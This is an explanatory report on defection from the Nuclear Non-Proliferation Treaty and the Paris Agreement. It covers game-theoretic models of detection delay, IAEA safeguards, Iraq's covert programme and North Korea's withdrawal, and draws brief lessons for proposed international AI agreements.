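# Defection from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and What It Implies for AI Agreements

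## What defection means, and how the two treaties are built

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the 2015 Paris Agreement is the main one on limiting climate change. Almost every state has joined each treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 190 parties to the NPT and 194 to the Paris Agreement. People who want governments to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) often take one or the other as a model.

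Under both treaties, states hold back from something they might otherwise do. NPT members without nuclear weapons do not build them, and Paris members emit less greenhouse gas than they otherwise would. Each member gains when the others hold back, and may gain more if it does not hold back itself. A state or company defects when it benefits from the restraint under an agreement but does not exercise that restraint itself. The term comes from game theory and implies neither illegality nor blame, so a state can defect without breaking any rule.

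### Four kinds of defection

Both treaties have been in force long enough to supply examples.

- Covert cheating means breaking an agreement in secret while remaining a member. Iran, an NPT member, had undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, according to a resolution by the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA (2026).
- A shallow pledge is a commitment so weak that keeping it changes little, and a missed pledge is one that a state fails to deliver. By September 2025, seven months after the deadline, only 57 of the 194 Paris parties had submitted their new climate plans, by Finke's account.
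- Withdrawal means leaving an agreement openly, under its own exit clause, as the United States has done with the Paris Agreement.
- A hold-out is a state that never joins and so has no duties under the agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT.

Inspectors are directly useful against only one of these, covert cheating, because the other parties need somebody to uncover it. Withdrawal and holding out are public from the first day, and anyone who checks the register can see a missed deadline. A shallow pledge is public too, but it can be hard to recognise as shallow because nobody can observe what the state would have done without it.

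The kinds of defection also differ legally. Covert cheating is a breach, and so is failing to submit a plan that a treaty requires. But a state that never joined has broken nothing, a state that gives proper notice may leave, and a government can keep a shallow pledge in full. An enforcement body that can act only after a violation can do nothing about these last three. The kinds also overlap in practice, as when North Korea broke the NPT and then announced its withdrawal.

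### Free-riding in numbers

Free-riding is defection in which an actor contributes little or nothing to a shared benefit that others pay for. Suppose that each of ten states can pay 4 for a measure that gives all ten a benefit of 1 each, whether or not they pay. Each payment of 4 produces a total benefit of 10, so the group as a whole gains. If all ten pay, each state receives 10 and nets 6 after subtracting its own payment.

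If one state stops paying, it still collects 9 from the other nine payments and spends nothing, so it is 3 better off than before. It gains 3 whatever the other states do, because its own payment always costs it 4 and returns it 1.

| Other states paying | Net result if this state pays | Net result if it does not | Gain from not paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

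If all ten governments follow this reasoning, nobody pays and each gets 0 instead of the 6 they could have had. The middle row shows a partial agreement. The five states that pay each net 1, so they are better off than with no agreement, while the five outside each get 5. A hold-out that joined would help the group but leave itself 3 worse off.

Climate policy fits this example fairly well, because a country bears most of the cost of its own emission cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. Nuclear weapons fit it less well. A state that builds a bomb not only fails to do its part for a safer world but can also threaten its neighbours, and those that kept their promises are worse off than if nobody had promised anything. Both the temptation to defect and the damage from defection can be larger than in climate policy, which partly explains why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors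 and the Paris Agreement does not.

### When repeated dealings sustain restraint

The ten-state example assumes that states make the decision only once. In reality they face it every year, and a government that cheats one year may lose the other states' cooperation in later years. How much this risk deters cheating depends heavily on the detection delay, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by the other parties.

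Some notation for a simple model:

- C is a state's yearly payoff while everyone, itself included, exercises restraint.
- T is its yearly payoff while it cheats and nobody has noticed.
- P is its yearly payoff after the agreement has collapsed.
- d is the yearly discount factor: a payoff of 1 next year is worth d today.
- k is the detection delay in years.

T is larger than C, and C is larger than P. The model assumes that the agreement collapses for good as soon as the others discover the cheating.

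A state thinking about cheating then faces a simple trade. In each year before discovery it gains T − C compared with staying honest. In each year after discovery it loses C − P. The later years count for less, because of discounting. Take the value today of a steady payoff that runs forever and divide it at the moment of discovery. A share d^k of that value lies after discovery, and the remaining share, 1 − d^k, lies before it. Cheating does not pay if the loss, weighted by the later share, is at least as large as the gain, weighted by the earlier share:

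d^k × (C − P) ≥ (1 − d^k) × (T − C)

Collecting the terms in d^k gives the condition for restraint to hold:

d^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

Put in words, enough of the future must still lie ahead at the moment of discovery for the punishment to hurt.

If T = 5, C = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, a state that cheats gains 2 a year while the cheating stays hidden and loses 2 a year afterwards. It ends up better off only if more than half of the discounted future passes before discovery, which takes about 6.6 years. On these numbers, inspectors who take five years to uncover a programme are fast enough to make cheating a net loss.

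If T rises to 12 and everything else stays the same, hidden cheating gains 9 a year against the same later loss of 2. The right-hand side of the condition becomes 9/11, or about 0.82, and the tolerable delay drops to about 1.9 years. Inspectors who take five years to detect cheating would therefore no longer deter it.

The tolerable delay also depends on how much a government cares about the future and how painful the agreement's collapse would be. A government that cares less about the future, with d = 0.8, can be trusted in the T = 5 case only if discovery comes within about 3.1 years. If the collapse is less painful, with P at 2.5 instead of 1, the limit falls from 6.6 years to about 2.1. Quick detection can partly make up for a weak response, but only while P is below C. If P rises to C, a state caught cheating loses nothing compared with honest membership, so the tolerable delay is zero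 and no inspectorate is fast enough.

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured a government's T or P in units like these. Three of the model's assumptions are also questionable. The first is that the agreement collapses as soon as cheating is discovered. Real governments argue about the evidence first, and each month of argument has the same effect as another month of detection delay. The second is that the cheater then drops to P, but a state that finishes a weapon before anyone notices may keep much of what it gained. The third is that the other parties carry out the punishment, which may not be in their interest.

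That last worry is acute for free-riding. With the ten-state numbers (C = 6, T = 9, P = 0, d = 0.9), the condition is met even if detection takes more than ten years, but this assumes that the other nine states would punish a defector by ending the scheme. When one state stops contributing, each of the nine drops from 6 to 5. Ending the scheme would take them from 5 to 0. The defector can see this too, and has good reason to doubt that they will do it. An agreement of this sort needs a penalty that falls mainly on the free-rider, or members who want to contribute anyway.

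### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the official text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has only eleven articles, and five of them contain most of the bargain.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a nuclear device since then.

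Non-nuclear-weapon states give up the most. Article II bars them from making nuclear weapons, accepting them from anyone, or seeking help in making them. Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. In exchange, Article IV preserves every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitating the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

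In this exchange, the promise not to build a bomb is much firmer than the promise to negotiate. It takes effect at once and inspectors can check it, whereas the treaty sets no deadline for negotiating and provides no inspectors for it. Sharing peaceful technology creates another difficulty, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. A member can therefore go a long way towards a bomb lawfully, provided it declares the material and does not divert it.

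The IAEA uses safeguards (accounting, cameras, seals and inspections) to verify that nuclear material is not diverted from peaceful use. Article III obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the agency, covering all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The same article bars every member from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material, so suppliers as well as inspectors can obstruct a secret programme. Safeguards must also avoid hampering a member's economic development, a limit that reflects how much the non-nuclear-weapon states cared about the civilian side of the deal.

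Members may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if they judge that extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests. The treaty has no article on penalties.

### From inspector to Board to Security Council

The NPT's limited enforcement runs through the IAEA, whose Statute is older than the treaty. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it at once. The Board must also report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

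The Board is a committee of 35 governments. Some hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the others by region. Each government has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority of those present and voting decides a question like this one. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) records that the Board censured Iran in June 2024 by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, over the opposition of Russia and China.

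Russia and China could not lose in that way at the Security Council. They are permanent members, along with the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and any one of the five can veto a binding measure such as sanctions. A state under suspicion therefore needs only one of them to veto such measures on its behalf. The same five are the NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states.

The Board does not need the Council to cut off the agency's assistance or to ask for the return of materials that the agency or its members have supplied. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority, on the Board's recommendation. These measures may worry a country that relies on the agency's help, but they are unlikely to stop one that has its own enrichment plants and has decided to get a bomb.

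Formal findings of safeguards non-compliance are rare. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, counted six cases up to that year. Article XII also sets no deadline for the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 (UK government, 2025), but did not vote to report it to the Council until 9 September 2026, about fifteen months later. This was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it (Al-Monitor, 2026).

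With T = 12 in the model above, the parties could tolerate a delay of up to 1.9 years between the start of cheating and its punishment. If the formal procedure were the only response and took fifteen months, inspectors would have about eight months to discover the cheating. In Iran's case, Israel and the United States acted outside that procedure, bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the same month as the finding, without waiting for the Council.

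### The bargain in the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement was made under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and only parties to that convention can join it. Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets a common goal of holding the rise in global average temperature well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. No article divides that goal into national shares. Instead, each party writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and must submit a new one every five years.

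The verbs in Article 4 affect how binding each provision is. A party "shall" prepare and communicate a plan that it "intends to achieve", and it "shall" pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it. A government that submits no plan has therefore failed in a duty, but one that submits a plan, makes a real attempt and misses the target has not, or at least not clearly. Each new plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition, as judged by the party itself. Rich countries "should" take the lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies.

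The Paris Agreement relies on publicity where other agreements use penalties. Parties' plans go into a public register. Under Article 13, every party regularly reports its emissions and its progress towards its plan, technical experts review the reports, and other governments discuss them. This framework must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive", and it gives some flexibility to developing countries that need it. A committee under Article 15 promotes compliance, and it must also be non-adversarial and non-punitive. Parties set their own commitments and face no penalty for missing them, a design that writers on treaties call pledge and review.

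A five-year cycle connects these parts. In each cycle, the parties hold a global stocktake to assess their collective progress towards the temperature goal, and the result informs the next round of national plans. The first stocktake was in 2023, and the plans that followed it were due in 2025. Because the stocktake assesses progress collectively, it can show that the plans together fall short without identifying which countries' plans are responsible.

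Governments might do more under such a system than they would alone, partly because ministers may dislike looking bad next to their neighbours. Campaigners and courts at home can also hold a government to its published target. And some states would gladly do more if they could see that others were doing their part, so regular reporting gives them that reassurance.

Secrecy is a minor problem under the Paris Agreement, since national reports and outside estimates expose most shortfalls within a few years. In the model's terms, the weak point is P, because a party that falls short loses some reputation but keeps everything else it had, including the benefit of other parties' cuts. It also has little reason to cheat in secret when it can openly promise less. Defection from the Paris Agreement is therefore likely to consist mostly of shallow and missed pledges, while defection by NPT members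 is likely to be mostly covert.

Both treaties are easy to leave. A party to the Paris Agreement can give notice after three years of membership and leave one year later, without giving a reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice.

### Early comparisons with AI

No one person clearly deserves credit for either comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy. An early one is Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed, though it doesn't make a comparison with the NPT. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists Turchin and colleagues, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, and Nindler among the relatively early authors to propose an inspection agency modeled on the IAEA. Sam Altman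 and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar proposal for superintelligence in 2023, when the phrase "IAEA for AI" was already becoming common.

Proposals for AI governance first drew on climate policy's way of assessing science. In 2018 France and Canada planned an international panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Whitfield later proposed a UN framework convention on AI, to be followed by a protocol, modeled on the 1992 climate convention. His protocol was to contain enforceable rules, so it differed considerably from pledge and review. It is harder to establish who first proposed the Paris Agreement itself as a model for AI.

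## Iraq before 1991: cheating while under inspection

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted regular IAEA inspections. During the 1980s it ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it at the same site the inspectors visited. The inspectors found the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA developed many of its current methods for detecting covert cheating in response.

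### How safeguards worked

Safeguards in the 1980s were mostly bookkeeping. A government declared its nuclear material and described the plants that held it. Plant operators recorded what came in, what went out and what remained. Inspectors compared those records with the government's reports, counted items and measured samples. Between visits, cameras filmed the storage areas, and seals showed whether anyone had opened a container. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary describes the accounts as the measure of fundamental importance, with cameras and seals as a complement.

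The same method is still used today. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that each plant must list the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material, and she suggests a similar inventory of hardware in AI data centres.

No inspectorate can account for every gram, so the IAEA had to decide how much missing material would matter. It calls this amount a significant quantity, which is roughly what a state might need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more.

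The agency also had to decide how quickly it should notice a loss of nuclear material. Its goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming everything else was ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
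| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These figures are from 2001, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same quantities and conversion times. Irradiated fuel has a longer deadline because time in a reactor makes it intensely radioactive and hard to process.

The inspection system is suited to catching a government that steals from its own declared stock of nuclear material, which Iraq mostly did not do. The IAEA plans its checks on the assumption that such a government might falsify records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant on inspection day.

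### What Iraq built

According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq planned in the 1970s to buy complete nuclear plants abroad. It expected the plants to come under safeguards, and thought it could either defeat the safeguards or build undeclared copies of the plants.

Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) became Iraq's main route to a bomb. An EMIS machine, or calutron, shoots a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 ions curve more tightly than the rest, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and then abandoned them for a more efficient process. The method wastes electricity, but a country can develop it largely on its own. According to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique*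 (1997), Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the secret project's managers had avoided foreign help because the risk of exposure outweighed the technical benefit. That explanation must be incomplete, since inspectors also found a large and successful network for buying equipment.

Iraq also worked on chemical enrichment and on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. It spread the work over many sites.

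| Site | Secret work there |
|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Enrichment research, small-scale plutonium separation, early weapons studies |
| Tarmiya | Main EMIS plant |
| Ash Sharqat | Planned duplicate of Tarmiya |
| Al Jesira | Uranium compounds to feed the enrichment machines |
| Rashdiya and Al Furat | Centrifuge development and manufacture |
| Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa | Weapon development and production |

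A programme like this needs uranium that no inspector has counted. Thorne, who had led one of the inspection teams, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of it. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq extracted some from its own phosphate ore.

### Why the accounts balanced

Before the war, inspectors came twice a year and saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, all at Tuwaitha. Thorne estimated that these areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about what else Iraq might be doing, but the agency had no hard information.

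The nuclear material listed in Iraq's safeguards accounts was there. When inspectors returned in May 1991, after heavy bombing, they soon located most of it, and Iraqi staff showed them the farmland where the staff had buried irradiated fuel for safety. An inspector who reported before the war that none of the listed material was missing would have been right.

Better measurement would not have helped. The IAEA considers a 90% chance of detecting a diversion high for its accounting checks, but that figure applies only to material taken from the declared stock. If a government feeds its secret plants with uranium it never declared, the accounting checks have no chance of detecting it.

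Article III of the NPT covers undeclared material as well as declared material, so the IAEA arguably had both the right and the duty to ask whether a declaration was complete. Inspectors were confined to the declared stock because the agency lacked information about undeclared sites and a practical way to get into them.

### The plan to use the safeguarded fuel

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq decided to divert declared material. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and a companion FAS page describe the crash programme. Iraq planned to dissolve its fresh and irradiated research reactor fuel, recover the highly enriched uranium, and enrich part of it further in a purpose-built cascade of 50 centrifuges. By January 1991 it was ready to begin the chemical work.

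The irradiated fuel included 35.58 kg of uranium-235 at 93% enrichment, or about 1.4 significant quantities. Under the 2001 goals, that amount would call for a check every three months. With two inspections a year, Iraq could have started the crash programme just after one visit and had about six months before the next, so even the part of the inspection system that worked was vulnerable.

Faster detection might not have deterred Iraq either, because Iraq had little left to lose. By late 1990 it had already invaded Kuwait and was facing war with a large coalition.

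### How the programme came to light

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and the related plants, and assigned the IAEA to inspect and dismantle them. Iraq first denied having any such material, although the IAEA had been checking Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel for years. Nine days later Iraq admitted to some material and facilities but left out its enrichment and weapons plants.

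The first inspection team found stripped and wrecked buildings, some of which Iraq had damaged further after the bombing. Iraq said the Tarmiya site was a transformer factory, but its power supply was far too large for one. Other governments then supplied intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left, and American veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron work studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be EMIS magnets.

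A second team went to find the equipment. Guards at one military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team arrived at the next camp unannounced. While guards argued at the front gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

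On 7 July 1991 Iraq declared three enrichment methods but maintained that it had complied with the NPT. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, Iraq's legal arguments included the claims that its research had not reached the stage that required notification and that its enriched uranium fell far below a 75 kg threshold. The IAEA rejected this defence. The threshold is a "significant quantity", the size of loss that inspectors must be able to detect, and it does not entitle a state to enrich smaller amounts in secret.

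Proof of weapons work came in September, when inspectors acting on intelligence seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad. Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in the car park for four days. One document described work on an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress its nuclear core. But the crash programme stayed hidden until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons effort, defected. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* calls the programme one of the most startling revelations that followed. By the time Kamel defected, inspectors had spent four years in Iraq with powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement gives them.

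### How close Iraq came

The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) dates the long-range programme to the early 1980s, which implies a detection delay of roughly a decade. That is longer than the 6.6 years that was tolerable in the milder of the previous section's two cheating examples.

Estimates of how much longer Iraq needed depend on the route:

- By enrichment, the Washington Institute judged that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.
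- By the crash programme, it might have made one or two weapons, but no sooner than 1991.

The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had succeeded in making a nuclear weapon. But it concluded, according to text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that Iraq was at or close to the "threshold of success" in producing highly enriched uranium with electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS).

Iraq had produced very little enriched uranium by then. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports 640 g at an average enrichment of 7.2% from Tuwaitha, and 685 g at 3% from Tarmiya, where eight large separators were in limited operation. The two amounts contained about 67 g of uranium-235, less than 0.3% of the 25 kg in a significant quantity, and neither site's uranium was highly enriched on average. Iraq had also separated about 5 g of plutonium.

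The earliest date, 1991, looks too early. The centrifuge cascade was still a plan, and the seized papers contained calculations and early work on detonators rather than a finished design. But the inspectors lacked documents on this question, a gap the Washington Institute called the most significant in their knowledge.

### From correct declarations to complete ones

Before Iraq, the IAEA asked whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning whether the listed material was where the state claimed. After Iraq, it also asked whether the declaration was complete. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2, which sorted the new measures by whether they needed new legal authority.

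Environmental sampling did not need new legal authority, at least in places inspectors could already enter. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect dust, and a laboratory looks for traces of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment leaves particles that have an unnatural mix of isotopes and are hard to clean away completely. Iraq had enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, so samples from there might well have revealed it, but only if inspectors had been near the right buildings.

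The agency also made wider use of outside information. It now compares a state's declarations with inspection results and with other sources, including news, scientific papers and what governments volunteer about each other. The 1991 inspections had shown how useful intelligence could be, but governments choose what to share and may be wrong or have an agenda.

Access to more places did require new authority, and in 1997 the agency adopted a model text for the Additional Protocol. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes it as a legal document that the IAEA negotiates with each state to add to the inspection rights in the state's existing agreement. A state that accepts it must report on all stages of its nuclear fuel cycle, including research and waste, and on its trade in specialised equipment. According to the Center for Arms Control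 and Non-Proliferation, inspectors may ask for "complementary access" to other places, including suspected nuclear facilities. These rights are much weaker than those the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq, who could also seize and destroy equipment.

With a Protocol in force, the agency can try to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first reached this conclusion in 1999. A state that earns it may get fewer routine inspections at some plants, which gives honest governments a practical reason to join the Protocol.

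### Who has accepted the Protocol

At the end of June 2025, 144 states had Protocols in force, and 138 of them also had the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the NPT requires of non-nuclear-weapon states (IAEA, 2025). The agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that Guinea and Somalia brought Protocols into force in 2026, which would bring the total to 146.

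Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Iran is the most worrying of these. It applied a Protocol provisionally from 2016 but stopped in 2021. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, and Argentina does not appear in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Brazil has none either, and Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the Protocol, a voluntary measure, the standard.

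A government planning to do what Iraq did could decline the Protocol. Refusal is only weak evidence that a government plans to cheat, as long as countries such as Brazil refuse on principle.

### Does the agency learn only from failure?

The Iraqi case supports the claim fairly well. Inspectors didn't need a new treaty to take environmental samples at places they could already visit, and outsiders had suspected Iraq for years, yet the big reforms came only after 1991. Even once the failure was known, the model Protocol took another six years.

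But "only" is too strong. The agency began developing detailed inspection criteria in 1988, before anyone had exposed Iraq's programme, although those criteria concerned declared material and would not have caught the programme. A better counterexample is the small quantities protocol, which excuses states with little nuclear material from most routine checks. According to the IAEA, the Board decided in 2005 the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. The IAEA mentions no scandal behind the decision. The change was still slow, and 15 states had the old version at the end of 2024.

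The agency can evidently spot a gap without a disaster. Getting governments to accept more intrusive inspection seems harder, and the largest step in that direction followed a failure. There are only a handful of cases, so it would be unwise to treat this as a general rule.

### The opposite error in 2003

By October 1997 the IAEA had carried out more than 1,000 monitoring inspections in Iraq, most of them unannounced. It had removed the weapons-usable material and believed it had a coherent picture of the old programme. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in late 2002, when the United States and Britain were claiming that Iraq had resumed its weapons work.

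In the meantime, outsiders had to extrapolate. In a 2002 study reported by RFE/RL, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research group, judged that Iraq could build a bomb within months if it obtained enough fissile material. That was a major condition, because obtaining the material is the hard part of building a bomb.

The inspectors checked the main allegations, and in March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's Director General, reported to the Security Council. They had found no indication of resumed nuclear activities at the sites they had inspected, and no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. The Iraq Inquiry recounts that the documents behind a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. Inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for anything except rockets. Iraq's industrial capacity had also deteriorated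 sharply. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. American investigators who searched the country afterwards found no revived nuclear programme.

Why did the inspectors' findings count for so little? One possible reason is their record in the same country. Suppose a government began 2003 believing that there was an even chance of a revived programme. If it thought that inspectors would find a real one 90% of the time, their failure to find anything should have cut its estimate to about 9%. If it remembered 1991 and put their chances at only 20%, the same result would have cut the estimate only to 44%. (The IAEA uses 90% and 20% as its high and low detection probabilities for accounting checks. Nobody measured them for Iraq.)

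The agency had never claimed certainty. In an earlier report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, it warned that searching a whole country cannot prove the absence of things that are easy to hide. It called the decision about how much uncertainty to accept "a policy judgement". The US and British governments also had reasons for war beyond the nuclear file, so even inspectors with a perfect record might not have changed their minds.

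## North Korea: leaving the treaty after breaking it

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Inspectors had failed to detect violations in Iraq, but in North Korea they found signs of hidden plutonium within about two months of starting work. The response to this discovery failed. North Korea refused further access, gave notice that it would leave, accepted a deal that froze its reactors for eight years, and then left in 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

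### Six years without full inspections

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. Under Article III of the treaty, a state that joins late must start negotiating a safeguards agreement by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months. North Korea's agreement was therefore due by June 1987. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, it took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late.

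In the meantime, a 1977 agreement covered only two research facilities. North Korea started up a small reactor of its own at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in 1986. Around 1987 it began building a reprocessing plant there to chemically extract plutonium from irradiated fuel. The fuel removed from the reactor in the late 1980s may have held enough plutonium for one or two bombs, according to IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. North Korea had visibly missed the deadline, but the NPT sets no penalty for missing it.

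### The plutonium that did not match

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors the resulting plutonium and liquid waste. The inspectors sampled both. Plutonium's mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium did not fit the fuel's declared history, and that the plutonium, the waste and the history could not all belong to a single run. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel than it admitted, but the agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

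Iraq had kept its declared material separate from its secret programme, so inspecting the material revealed nothing about the programme. North Korea made the mistake of showing inspectors material that contradicted its account.

The IAEA suspected that two sites at Yongbyon held waste from an undeclared run. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had a level below ground. North Korea refused to let the officials return, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on intelligence from another country. This worry was not absurd for a state still formally at war. The IAEA replied that a military site was not exempt if the agency had reason to think it relevant, and later offered to discuss ways to limit the security risk.

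On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, Director General of the IAEA, requested a special inspection, which goes beyond the places inspectors routinely visit, and North Korea refused. North Korea's safeguards agreement already gave the IAEA the right to request one, but the agency had never used that right on an undeclared site.

### The exit clause and the first notice

North Korea invoked Article X(1) of the NPT on 12 March 1993 instead of opening the sites. The clause lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must notify all other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and describe the events in its notice. (Finke gives the notice period as six months in an appendix, but the treaty text sets it at three.) The departing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough,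 and it needs no one's approval.

North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the demand for a special inspection as its reasons for leaving the treaty. If a demand for inspection is a valid reason, a state under suspicion can justify leaving by citing the investigation.

On 1 April, only seven weeks after Blix's request, the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and decided to report it to the Security Council. According to a United Nations account, the Council voted 13 to 0 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply. The Council did not order any action. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's 2005 article *NPT Withdrawal*, the four permanent members other than China, and most of the rest of the Council, seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons, but China would not agree.

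On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States. For the next year it allowed inspectors to maintain their equipment but not to do the rest of their work. Then in May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel, which it claimed was the reactor's first load. Inspectors could have tested this claim by measuring the fuel, but North Korea unloaded it in a way that made the measurements impossible.

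On 10 June 1994 the Board suspended all non-medical technical assistance. Three days later North Korea quit the IAEA, though not the NPT. The United States was preparing to attack the reactor and the reprocessing plant when former President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and found the government willing to negotiate.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and reprocessing plant, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze. In return, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, and the United States would arrange for light-water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Light-water reactors are less convenient for making bomb material.

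The deal did not require North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until it was due to receive the new reactors' key nuclear parts. This delay made the deal possible, but it also gave North Korea years in which it could receive oil while keeping its plutonium hidden. After 17 rounds of technical talks, the IAEA had made no progress on the main issues. It estimated in 2000 that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years. The supplier expected to deliver the key parts in mid-2005, so the work had to start by about mid-2002, but North Korea had not even agreed to discuss it.

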